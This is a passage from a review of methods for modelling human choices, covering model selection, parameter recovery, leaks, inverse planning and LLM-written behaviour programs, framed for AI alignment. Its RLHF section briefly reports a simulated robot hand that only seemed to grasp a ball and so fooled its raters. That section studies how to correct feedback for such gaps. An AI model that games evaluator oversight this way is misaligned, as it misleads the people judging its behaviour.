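Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values. Researchers choose the model with the lowest score.

Take 100 choices between two options. To compare fits, it helps to turn the likelihood into a geometric mean, the constant probability per choice that would give the same product. Suppose a one-parameter model reaches 0.60 and a four-parameter model reaches 0.62:

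| Model | k | Mean probability | −2 ln L | k ln n | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 0.60 | 102.2 | 4.6 | 106.8 |
| Flexible | 4 | 0.62 | 95.6 | 18.4 | 114.0 |

The simple model has the better score despite its worse fit. The flexible model would match that score if its mean probability were about 0.643. At 0.62, it would match the simple model if the person had made about 250 choices, because the advantage in fit grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number.

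The result also depends on the penalty. The Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a common alternative, adds 2 per parameter regardless of the number of choices. The simple model has an AIC of 104.2 and the flexible model 103.6, so the flexible model is slightly better by this measure. Each criterion is correct under different assumptions, and Wilson and Collins suggest testing both on simulated data to see which works for a given set of models.

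The penalty can account for much of a published result. In one test, Rmus and colleagues compared a one-parameter model written by an LLM with the best model from the literature, which had four parameters. The average scores were 39.4 and 52.0. Three extra parameters add 3 ln n to the score, which matches that gap at about 66 choices per person and exceeds it with more. The new model may therefore have won because it predicted choices about as well with fewer parameters, not because it predicted them better.

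BIC penalizes only fitted parameters. If the 40-minute limit is written into the commuter program's code, it adds nothing to the penalty, even if a researcher tried 30 other limits first. This is a particular concern when a computer generates hundreds of candidate programs, because the search can tune constants and add branches without raising k.

### Three ways to hold data back

A more direct test is to fit the model on some of the data and score its predictions on the rest. A model that has been fitted to chance patterns in the first part will predict the second part badly. The way the researcher divides the data determines what else the test measures.

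Splitting by trial tests whether a person's fitted parameters still apply to that person later. For the commuter, this means fitting β to the mornings from January to June and predicting July to December. Kwon and colleagues do this during their search, fitting on the first half of each person's trials and scoring on the second. The model keeps running across the boundary, so the values it has built up by the halfway point carry over. They calculate BIC on the second half. Since the parameters weren't fitted to that half, BIC's penalty no longer corrects for overfitting and only favours short models.

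An equation can score well on later trials but suit only the people whose choices were used to select it. To test for this, Kwon and colleagues choose an equation using 80% of the participants and report its score on the other 20%. They still fit the parameters to the first half of each new participant's trials, so the score tests the form of the equation and not particular parameter values. Predicting a stranger's choices is harder for a robot, because it has no earlier choices to fit and must start with parameters from other people.

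If a search tries many models, the best model's score on the data used to select it is partly luck. If the scores of 30 models differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations better than the mean. One run of GeCCo produces 30 candidates, three in each of ten rounds. Rmus and colleagues therefore use three sets of data: one for the LLM's prompt, one for choosing among its models, and one for the final comparison.

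Splitting the data by task is the hardest test, and the closest to what alignment researchers need when predicting someone's behaviour in a new environment. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022) found that the best-fitting learning model differed across three similar tasks. In one, participants learned which flower each butterfly preferred, and the best model had a learning rate of zero for negative outcomes. In another, a gold coin moved without warning between two boxes. With a rate of zero, finding a box empty would not lower its value, so a researcher who treated that rate as a fixed trait would predict choices in the coin task badly.

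### Recovering known parameters

Researchers cannot tell from these scores alone whether the fitted parameters are right, because two quite different sets of parameters can predict almost the same choices. For example, a slow learner with firm preferences (a learning rate of 0.1 and a β of 6) and a faster but noisier one (0.2 and 3) both repeat choice A with probability 0.57 after it is rewarded once. After three rewards in a row, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.68. The model fits both players well, but researchers cannot tell from a short record which player made the choices.

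Parameter recovery checks whether fitting a model gives the correct parameters, before using it on real data. The researcher simulates choices with known parameters, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the known values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a simple learning model that chose between two slot machines 1,000 times, with rewards on 20% and 80% of plays. Recovery was fairly good when β was between 1 and 10 and worse outside that range. At very high β, the model nearly always chooses the better machine, so raising β further changes almost nothing. At very low β, the model barely uses the values it has learned, so the learning rate has little influence on its choices.

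Recovery tests can also show how leaving a habit out of the model distorts the estimates. Wilson and Collins simulated players who leaned towards the left-hand machine and fitted them with and without a term for the lean. Without it, the estimates of both β and the learning rate were much worse. Suppose a player has a β of 5 and favours the left-hand machine as if it were worth 0.4 more, and each machine is better by 0.2 on half the trials. The player takes the better machine on 61% of trials, and a model with no term for the lean would put β at about 2.3 because it treats the lean as random error. A system that used this figure would underestimate how strongly the player responds to differences in value.

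*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* (2026) gives an example of what researchers accept as good recovery. For 120 simulated participants per model, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.75 for the only parameter of one model and above 0.9 for every parameter of the other. The simulations used the range of values found in real participants, because a parameter can be easy to recover in one range and nearly impossible to recover in another. Even perfect recovery applies only to the best case, in which the researcher fits the same model that produced the choices. It also cannot show that a parameter labelled as value represents what the person wants, which no amount of behavioural data can establish by itself.

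### Recovering the right model

Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. Researchers simulate data from each candidate, fit all the candidates to each data set, and count how often they select the model that generated the data. The counts go into a confusion matrix, with a row for each generating model and a column for each selected model.

Wilson and Collins tried five models on the two slot machines, including random pressing, simple learning, a pure habit of repeating choices, and a mixture of learning and habit. When choices could be very noisy, BIC picked the mixture in only 30% of the data sets that the mixture had produced, and a simpler, incorrect model in the rest. The mixture has four parameters, and with 1,000 choices BIC adds a penalty of 6.9 points for each, so a small improvement in fit does not offset the penalty for the extra parameters. When they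 repeated the test with less noise, the models became much easier to tell apart.

The matrix can also mislead if one reads it in the wrong direction. Random pressing always fitted best when it had produced the data. But when random pressing fitted best, the probability that it had produced the data was only 54%, assuming all five models were equally likely beforehand. Random pressing must therefore have fitted best in about a fifth of the data sets produced by the other four models, on average. When the mixture fitted best, the probability that it had produced the data was 97%. A researcher who discards participants because random pressing fits them best may be excluding many who were learning but chose noisily.

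More participants make it easier to choose reliably between models. Piray argued in 2025 that many published comparisons have too few, although *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray’s power analysis for computational model selection* disputes his assumptions. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* observes that recovery checks are now common but researchers agree little on how to calculate the sample size they need.

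A better experiment can also help. In *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to choose how often each slot machine should pay. It simulated the competing models under many possible settings and looked for those whose data would best show which model was true. The resulting designs recovered the right model more often than designs common in the literature, and separated the parameters better. The method needs only simulated data, so it also works for models whose likelihoods are too complicated to calculate.

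### Running the fitted model by itself

A model can fit a person's choices better than every model it is compared with and still fail to reproduce the person's behaviour. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2017), show this with a task in which one symbol gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 15 trials. They simulated a player who learned by Q-learning with some noise and fitted two simple models to the choices. One stays with the same symbol after a win and switches after a loss. The other repeats its last choice with a fixed probability, regardless of reward.

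The repetition model had the higher likelihood. It bases each prediction on the player's real previous choice, so once the player has learned about the swap and switched, the model correctly predicts that the player will repeat the new choice. When Palminteri and colleagues ran the model on its own previous choices instead, it could not follow the swap at all. They compare it to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which beats chance but could never produce a realistic year of weather.

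The repetition model would be adequate for some purposes, such as a robot that has to predict only its owner's next action, since it can observe each real action and update. The failure matters if the robot has to predict the whole afternoon, because it must then feed the model's own predictions back in as input.

Simulation can also show that a fitted model performs a task better than the learner it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins used a task in which a picture showed which of three actions would be rewarded, and simulated a "blind" learner that ignored the pictures. They then fitted a model that used the pictures to the blind learner's choices. The model predicted those choices with higher probability than it predicted the choices of a noisier learner that did follow the model. Yet when they simulated the fitted model, it learned the task far better than the blind learner had. A high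 likelihood per choice is therefore hard to interpret alone, especially since the best possible score for a person who chooses inconsistently (the noise ceiling) is below 1 and usually unknown.

The check works best when researchers choose beforehand which pattern a model must reproduce. Palminteri and colleagues describe an experiment on learning from gains and losses. A standard model predicted that people would afterwards rate the symbols in order of what they had paid. Instead, context distorted people's ratings, as would happen if each symbol's value depended on whether it had appeared among gains or among losses. This rules out the standard model as an account of those ratings, though a model that includes context may still fail on some other pattern. There is no rule for how closely a simulation must match the data. Palminteri and colleagues also surveyed about 300 papers and found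 that up to 82% of modelling studies did not simulate their models.

### Leaks and contamination

Testing a model on held-out data cannot reveal a leak that occurs in every data set. The model may be using the choice it is supposed to predict (an answer leak) or something that happened later (a future-outcome leak). In the two-step task, for example, a program can use the screen that appeared after the first choice to guess that choice correctly on about 70% of trials, without any theory of the player. The guess works equally well for new people and later trials.

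Small programming errors can have the same effect. In Python, an index of −1 refers to the last item in a list, so code that looks up "the previous reward" on the first trial may return the final reward of the experiment. Kwon and colleagues' automated search screens candidates for such errors. Running the model by itself is another good safeguard, because future outcomes don't exist yet in a simulation. Researchers can also introduce leaks when they prepare the data. If they estimate the group curve of a hierarchical model from everybody and then test on some of the same people, the test is not independent.

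Contamination is a problem when an LLM writes the models. The hybrid model of the two-step task dates from 2011, and any recent LLM was almost certainly trained on descriptions of it. If the LLM proposes something similar, it may be drawing more on the published paper than on the data in the prompt. If the data set is public, the LLM may also have been trained on it, including the data from participants whom the researchers held back.

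If the LLM borrowed from the literature, that doesn't matter to a robot's designer who only wants good predictions. It is a serious problem for a scientist who claims that the search discovered a mechanism, or that independent evidence confirms an old one. Rmus and colleagues used LogProber, a method for detecting text that an LLM has probably seen before, and found no trace of contamination in their prompts. This suggests that the LLM hadn't seen the data, but it can't show that the LLM had never read about the models. They also simulated data from known models and tested whether GeCCo could find them, which addresses the problem more directly. This test would be most convincing with an unpublished rule, which the LLM could find only in the choices.

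### When the optimiser changes the parameters

A model's parameter estimates can depend on which optimiser a researcher used, although they would not if every optimiser found the single best set of parameters. In *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues fitted learning models to ten data sets from humans and animals, using two methods. The first was the Nelder–Mead method, the usual choice in psychology, which compares the likelihood at a small cluster of points and moves the cluster towards the better ones. The second was a pipeline that uses neural networks and optimisation methods from deep learning. Models fitted either way predicted choices about equally well, but their parameter estimates differed.

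This can happen because very different parameters, like those of the slow, firm player and the fast, noisy one, can give nearly the same likelihood, so where a search stops depends on how it moves. The deep learning estimates were better on several tests. Their accuracy dropped less between training and test data, small changes to them did less harm, and they came closer to the true values when Xiong and colleagues simulated short records. They were also more consistent when the same person repeated a task. This consistency matters because researchers often treat a learning rate as a lasting trait, but *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* cites an earlier study that found only poor to moderate agreement between sessions.

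These results favour the newer pipeline, but a smaller drop from training to test can mean that a method stopped short of the exact maximum and so fitted less of the noise in the training data. Some of the pipeline's advantage might then come from the same protection against overfitting that a hierarchical model or a sensible prior provides. Either way, a difference between two published learning rates may partly reflect the software, so anyone who wants to interpret a parameter, and not just predict with it, has good reason to fit the model by a second method and check whether the estimate changes.

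## People modelled as planners with goals, beliefs and biases

People usually walk down a hallway to get somewhere. An observer who models a person as a planner can work backwards from the person's steps to their probable goal. This is inverse planning, and AI researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning when the goal is a reward function.

### Running a planner backwards

The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. For every goal on the list, the planner computes what a person with that goal would do at each point along the way. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

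P(goal | steps) ∝ P(goal) × P(step 1 | goal) × P(step 2 | goal) × ...

Apart from the prior, this is the likelihood that researchers use to fit a learning rate, with a goal in place of the parameter.

Suppose a household robot sees its owner get up from the desk, either to make tea in the kitchen or to fetch the post from the front door, and the two goals are equally likely. The owner takes three steps. Each has a probability of 0.8 if the owner wants tea and 0.4 if the owner wants the post. Together the steps have a probability of 0.512 if the goal is tea and 0.064 if it is the post, so the probability of tea is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.064), or about 0.89. If the owner makes tea one time in ten, the same three steps raise the probability of tea from 0.1 to about 0.47.

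The planner calculates the 0.8 and the 0.4, usually by applying the softmax rule to how much each step helps with the goal. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum presented the method in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another's actions.

An observer who treats a person's systematic mistakes as softmax noise can misjudge what that person wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day but regrets smoking and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

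### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues model a person as a probabilistic program, which makes some of its choices at random. The program's output is a walk through a small town. Given a walk, software computes which inputs to the program would make that walk likely. The inputs are how much the walker values each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how noisy their choices are, and how they discount the future.

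The discounting is hyperbolic, so a small reward nearby can outweigh a larger one further off. The planner also has to predict the walker's later choices, because the value of a step depends on what comes after it. A naive walker expects to weigh the options later just as they do now, while a sophisticated walker knows that a temptation will grow stronger as they get closer to it.

In one example, Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns into a donut shop on the way, even though another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started. To see how this can happen, let a donut be worth 6 to her and a meal at the café 14, and divide each by 1 plus the distance in blocks:

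| Where Alice is | Nearer donut shop | Donut shop on the route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 (3 blocks) | 1.2 (4 blocks) | 2.0 (6 blocks) |
| At the door of the shop on the route | 0.75 (7 blocks) | 6.0 (0 blocks) | 4.7 (2 blocks) |

At the start the café has the highest value, so Alice, who is naive, heads for it. Four blocks later the donut has the highest value, and she goes into the donut shop. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would go into the donut shop if she passed it, so she takes an eight-block detour to the café, which is worth 1.56 to her at the start, slightly more than the nearer donut shop.

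Leaving noise aside, Alice would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop if the café were worth less than 10.5 to her, and would have walked past the other one if the café were worth more than 18. She therefore values the café between 1.75 and 3 times as much as the donut, even though she ate the donut. An observer whose model leaves out temptation can only explain this walk as noise, because someone who preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer shop and someone who preferred the café would have kept walking.

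Beth may instead have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop on the way was closed. The program keeps both explanations open. It links a high value for noodles to a belief that the shop is open, because if Beth knew it was closed, her walk would not be evidence of how much she likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They showed each of 120 people one of the two walks, after two earlier ones that suggested a preference for the café. People found it most plausible that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth was avoiding it. Another 71 people, who saw no earlier walks, wrote their own explanations. These mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three leading explanations for each walk matched theirs. Temptation ranks lower here because it explains Alice's walk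 only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

In the last test, the walker ate donuts twice and took the detour to the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers a preference for donuts. The full program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. This is weak support, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points (the paper gives 7), so opinion may have been evenly divided. A cartoon walker also has no real preferences, so the program could only be compared with people's opinions. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. They also wrote the bias into the program by hand, whereas some later researchers have tried to learn it from data.

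### Recognising a goal from a failed plan

Alice misjudges her future self, but she can work out every route in town without error. Real people plan a little way ahead, act, and plan again, and sometimes find out too late that they have used up something they needed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a planner that works this way. It sets a random limit on how many situations to examine, follows the most promising partial plan it finds, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. With their usual settings, the limit averages about 38 situations, in a maze with around 100,000.

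The maze contains locked doors, keys that work only once, and three gems of different colours. In one case the walker wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door, but gets stuck because it uses its first key on the first door instead of collecting the other keys it needs. An observer who assumes perfect planning would take this as evidence that the walker doesn't want the blue gem, because a perfect planner who wanted it wouldn't waste the key. An observer who assumes limited planning would take the same move as evidence that the walker does want the blue gem, because the door leads towards it. A robot that assumes limited planning could offer to help the walker get the blue gem, while one that assumes perfect planning might offer help with the wrong gem.

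To infer the goal, the observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every step, it extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to guesses that predicted the step, and occasionally replaces poor guesses with copies of better ones. It does not have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the walker's goal at several points along ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the algorithm's and 0.51 with those of an observer that assumed a softmax planner, even though this observer received the full paths in advance. On one path the walker turned back to fetch a second key, and people took this as a sign that it wanted the blue gem. The softmax observer still rated the yellow one more likely, because a planner that errs at random on each step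 will quite often undo the step it has just taken. With only eight people this is a pilot study, but the pattern fits the theory. The algorithm was also tested on paths made by five real people. Three quarters of the way along these paths, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a task about spelling words with blocks.

### The cost of computing every plan

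Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve the person's planning problem once for every hypothesis about the person. Evans and colleagues tried every combination of parameter values on a grid. The number of combinations grows as quickly as it does when fitting a learning model, and each one also requires computing a plan. This approach is rarely feasible in environments larger than a town with a few streets.

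Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the cost on simulated paths. In this table, accuracy is how often the method ranks the right goal first three quarters of the way along the path, and time is the average per step:

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Softmax planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 seconds | 92%, 0.2 seconds |
| Maze with gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 seconds | 33%, 154 seconds |
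| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 seconds | 56%, 64 seconds |
| Attacks on a computer network | 20 | 87%, 28 seconds | 5%, 1,069 seconds |

The taxi task has only 125 possible situations, so the softmax planner can solve it completely, and it is both faster and more accurate there. In the maze and the network task, its accuracy is no better than guessing because it reached its computation limit before it found useful values. These low scores are therefore evidence of how much computation the planner needs, not of whether the softmax rule describes the walker. When the planner knew in advance which situations the path would pass through, which no observer could know in practice, it ranked the right goal first 80% of the time in the maze and every time in the network task. Even with the computation limit, the planner takes 28 seconds per step, which would be too slow for a robot that has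 to keep up with a person.

A separate problem is that somebody has to write the list of goals, and may leave out the real one. If the robot's owner is going to the kitchen to water a plant, but the list contains only tea and the post, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability between those two. The robot then assigns 89% probability to a goal the owner doesn't have, and more steps in the same direction will raise that figure.

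### Goals as programs

One way to extend the list of hypotheses is to define a language in which people could state their goals, and count everything expressible in it as a hypothesis. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, point out how odd people's goals can be. One man set out to park in every space in his supermarket's car park. No single position of the car shows whether he has succeeded, so a reward function for this goal has to track which spaces he has already used.

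They let people explore a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and asked each of them to invent a game for one player, with a scoring system. This produced 98 usable games, which the researchers translated by hand into a small programming language. A game of throwing balls into a bin looks roughly like this:

```
preference good_throw:
    first: the player holds a ball
    then:  the ball moves and the player is not holding it
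    then:  the ball lies still in the bin
scoring:
    1 point for each good_throw
```

An interpreter can run the program on a recording of someone's actions and return a score. Because the program's parts are separate, changing "bin" to "desk" or adding "from the rug" gives a new goal. Participants also reused parts across their games. Five patterns accounted for almost half of all the components in the 98 games, though half of the 126 distinct patterns appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects, with players asked to throw balls and stack blocks but never to stack balls.

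Most programs the language allows would make absurd games, so the researchers also needed a measure of which goals a person might plausibly have. They made many damaged copies of the real games by randomly regrowing parts of them, then fitted a score based on 89 features that separated the originals from the copies. A search procedure then used the score to evolve 2,000 new games of many types.

A hundred people rated real and generated games without knowing which were which. When a generated game was of a type that a participant had also invented, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of real games on any of seven measures, including fun and how human the game seemed. On a five-point scale, generated games of types that no participant had invented scored about 1.4 points lower than real ones on human-likeness, and about one point lower on how fun they were to play and how easy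 they were to understand. Their parts often made sense individually but didn't form a coherent game. Agreement between raters was fairly low, which makes small differences hard to detect, so the lack of a significant difference for the first group doesn't show that those games are as good as real ones.

The study is about how people invent goals, but Davidson and colleagues suggest the programs could also help recognise them, by serving as the prior in inverse planning. This would replace a list of three gems with an unlimited range of goals, each still readable. Davidson and colleagues leave this to future work, and it would take more computation, because each new goal needs its own plan. The language the programs are written in also took a lot of manual work and covers only one room. The researchers don't know how to write a goal such as doing well at school as a program of this kind.

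### Letting a language model write the hypotheses

LLMs make hypotheses easier to generate, because they can suggest a few plausible goals or beliefs for almost any situation described in words. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM for every part of inverse planning that a researcher used to do by hand. "ToM" stands for theory of mind.

In one of the test stories, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them into an anniversary bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The LLM first picks out the facts and proposes a small model with three variables: the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. It suggests possible values for the hidden variables and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely she is to have noticed the damage.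 Bayesian inference then gives the probability of each answer. This first model leaves the answer uncertain because it doesn't take into account that Kavya goes on to use the roses, which she probably wouldn't do if she knew they were damaged.

To decide whether to enlarge a model, AutoToM gives it a score:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0.69 for two equally likely answers and 0.33 when one of them has a probability of 0.9. A variable that reduces the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 is worth adding if α, the penalty for adding it, is below about 0.37. If no extra variable helps enough, the method goes one step further back in the story. The score does not account for accuracy, however, so a variable that makes the method confident in a wrong answer raises it just as much.

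On five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 81% correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the LLM it runs on, answering directly. Models whose variables researchers chose by hand reached 83%, so automating that choice lowered accuracy only slightly. AutoToM's advantage over GPT-4o was largest on long stories about people searching for things at home (76% against 44%) and small on short everyday stories (87% against 82%). GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may gain less from the method. Zhang and colleagues report that the LLM sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, gives inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a variable that matters. The method needs many LLM calls for each question. Jha and colleagues later compared it with their faster method, which predicts people's behaviour with rule-like programs.

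In AutoToM the LLM estimates each probability separately, so the estimates may be inconsistent with one another. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) instead have the LLM write a complete probabilistic program for each situation, in the same language that Evans and colleagues used. Standard software then runs the program and computes the probabilities without the LLM.

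They tested this on stories about sports tournaments, in which people judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win next. The stories don't involve planning, but they pose a similar problem, since a loss can come from weakness or lack of effort. In the hardest version, other participants had added their own details. When someone wrote that an athlete had just had an energy drink, which a model written in advance could not have covered, the LLM added a line to the program that multiplied that athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

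The programs' answers matched people's averages about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They were closer to people's answers than the same LLM's answers were, whether it answered directly or reasoned in words first, especially in the version with added details. The LLM's own answers tended to shift too much after a surprise, such as a single loss by a runner who usually won. In the biathlon, though, the two approaches did about equally well. The programs also contained mistakes. In some, a pulled muscle had no effect in the next match, until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for dealing with time. The programs' answers also varied less than people's do, partly because the LLM kept close to the example programs in its prompt. Wong and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an old model, and did not compare their method with LLMs trained for reasoning.

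### What an evaluator believes the AI did

In RLHF the roles are reversed: the person watches the AI system act and then judges it, based on what they believe they saw. In a 2017 experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it, so the raters approved and the robot learned the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. Approval of the hand that only seemed to hold the ball then counts as evidence that people want the ball grasped.

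They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and give each feature a weight for how much the person likes it:

rating = sum over features of (strength the evaluator believes it has) × weight

true value = sum over features of (strength it really has) × weight

Both equations use the same weights, so an algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs can infer the weights from the ratings and then apply them to what really happened.

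Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who checks computer code. The evaluator gives 3 points for code that works and would subtract 5 for a security vulnerability, and the algorithm already knows about the 3. The evaluator then misses a vulnerability in working code and rates it 3. An algorithm that assumes the evaluator notices everything will infer that vulnerabilities do no harm. An algorithm with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs will infer nothing about vulnerabilities from this rating, which is safer but still leaves the size of the penalty unknown.

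Next the evaluator sees similar code, notices the vulnerability and gives a rating of −2. With the belief model, the algorithm can compute the weight as −2 − 3, or −5. Without it, the algorithm has two conflicting ratings for seemingly equivalent programs, and the best compromise is a weight of −2.5, half the true figure. The algorithm can therefore still learn the correct weight after the evaluator's oversight, as long as its belief model accounts for the oversight and the evaluator notices the same kind of flaw elsewhere.

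In general, the ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's features are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw in the examples. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability, this condition fails, and even a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings perfectly. Prior knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap. In another example, a child rates stories that differ in four features. Four suitable stories are enough to find the weight she gives each feature, and three are enough if the algorithm already knows that her liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

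All of this assumes that somebody knows which features matter to the evaluator and what the evaluator believes about each example. A mistake here would be serious, because an evaluator who noticed the vulnerability and didn't mind it would also give a rating of 3. Whether that rating is interpreted as ignorance or approval depends entirely on the belief model. More generally, the same behaviour fits many combinations of planner and reward.

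Lang and Forré relax the assumption by showing that a broader model is enough, provided it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the evaluator's true model allows. If the ratings still determine a single answer under the broader model, that answer is correct. But a broader model leaves at least as much undetermined as the true one, so it may need more varied examples. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, because interpretability researchers have found that simple linear maps can translate these into features people understand. The proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it in experiments. The AI model would also have to detect the vulnerabilities that the evaluator misses, since knowing that a vulnerability is worth minus 5 points is useful only if the vulnerability can be found in the code.

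## People modelled as programs that follow rules

Inverse planning assumes that a person takes each step because of where it leads. Much everyday behaviour may not need that explanation. In *When Other People Feel Like “Robots”*, the psychologists Ullman and Bass give the example of someone at a coffee shop who takes your order and asks whether you would like milk. You probably don't wonder which beliefs and desires led to the question, because the person is just following a script. They also ran two studies, with 4,528 participants in total, on how people detect automatic behaviour in others, and argue in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* that research on theory of mind has largely left this ability unexplored.

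### One behaviour, two explanations

A script, as Jha and colleagues use the idea, is a program with a few internal states. The current state is all that the program remembers. At every step, one function updates the state and another picks an action:

new state = u(old state, last action, current observation)

action = π(new state)

A finite state machine is a script with two functions. One determines the action from the current state, and the other determines the next state from the current state and the latest input. Video games use these machines to control crowds of characters with little computation. For example, a guard patrols the border until an intruder appears, then gives chase. Neither function has to compare the results of different actions, so the script can run without representing a goal.

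Suppose a father is moving toys from the living-room floor to the chairs. His script might be:

```
if state is "empty-handed":
    go to the nearest toy on the floor and pick it up
    state = "carrying"
otherwise:
    go to the nearest chair and put the toy on it
    state = "empty-handed"
```

Or he may have a plan. He wants to vacuum the floor, and the chairs are the nearest place to put things. After three toys, both models have predicted exactly the same steps, so the record cannot favour either. Their predictions differ only when something in the situation changes:

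| Change | The script predicts | The plan predicts |
|---|---|---|
| An empty toy box stands nearer than the chairs | He puts the next toy on a chair | He puts the next toy in the box |
| A newspaper is lying on the floor | He leaves it there | He picks it up |
| He finds that the vacuum cleaner is broken | He carries on | He stops |

The difference matters to a robot meant to help him, because it could carry toys to the chairs in one case and fetch the toy box in the other.

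The boundary between following rules and planning is not always sharp. Even the rule "go to the nearest toy" involves finding a route. In three of the ten scripts that Jha and colleagues wrote for their experiments, the script sets the targets and a search algorithm finds the best path to them.

### How ROTE chooses among programs

Jha and colleagues' method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), looks for a script that could explain a short record of behaviour. An LLM reads the record and writes 30 Python programs that might have produced it. ROTE instructs the LLM to keep the programs short and to assume that the person moves between a few internal states and always acts the same way in the same state, even if the person is really pursuing a goal. If a program crashes or predicts none of the 20 observed steps, ROTE requests a replacement, at most twice.

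The noise rule from the commuter example then gives each program a likelihood. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, the predicted action gets a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five gets 0.02. Each additional correct prediction therefore multiplies a program's likelihood by 0.9 / 0.02, or 45. Over 20 steps, the likelihood of a program that matches 18 actions is 45⁴, or about 4 million, times that of a program that matches 14. For the commuter, who has only two roads to choose from, the ratio would be about 6,600.

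ROTE multiplies each program's likelihood by a prior, which is the probability that the LLM would write that program. This probability is the product of the probabilities of all the program's tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer programs generally have a lower prior. If the tokens have a probability of 0.9 on average, a program with 100 extra tokens has a prior about 38,000 times smaller, and has to predict nearly three more steps correctly to make up for it. Jha and colleagues justify the preference for short programs with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, in which the shortest program that generates the data is the best guide to what comes next.

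ROTE predicts the next action by running the programs from the current situation and weighting each one's prediction by its prior times its likelihood. Jha and colleagues tried keeping only the top program, the top ten, or all 30, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. One would expect this if a single program usually has nearly all the weight.

Such heavy weighting can also mislead, because the weights only compare the programs with one another. If the best of the 30 matches 8 steps out of 20, the next best matches 6, and their priors are equal, the best program still gets about 2,000 times the weight of the other. Yet the observed steps would be about 155,000 times more probable if the person were choosing at random than if they were following that program. Adding a random chooser to the candidates would reveal the poor fit. The calculation also treats each step as separate evidence.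 If someone takes four steps to walk around a puddle, a program that happens to match the detour as well as the rest of their behaviour gets 4 million times the weight of one that matches everything except the detour.

### Predicting scripted agents and people

Jha and colleagues ran most of their tests in a small grid world with walls and coloured blocks. An agent can move in four directions, stay still, or pick up and put down blocks. Two of their ten scripts show the difference between following a rule and planning. One agent follows the outer wall clockwise. The other heads for the four corners in turn by the best route it can find, avoiding coloured blocks. With no blocks near the wall, both walk around the edge. If a block lies on the edge, the first agent walks over it and the second goes around it.

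The ROTE paper compares ROTE with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to copy recorded behaviour, in this case 900 earlier runs of the same scripts. AutoToM does inverse planning with hypotheses from an LLM. The third method asks an LLM what the agent will do next.

Two main studies involved people. In the first, ten participants each acted out all ten scripts, making 30 moves per script. In the second, 25 others watched 20 moves from one of these runs and predicted the next five. In a further test, people predicted the behaviour of the original scripted agents. The predictors had an advantage over ROTE because they first saw three other runs by the same agent.

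The next table gives the best accuracy each method reached with any of three small LLMs. The first two rows are for predictions several steps ahead. The third is for predictions of the next action of LLM-controlled agents doing chores in a simulated home, where there are 19 kinds of action.

| Who is acting | ROTE | LLM asked directly | AutoToM | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
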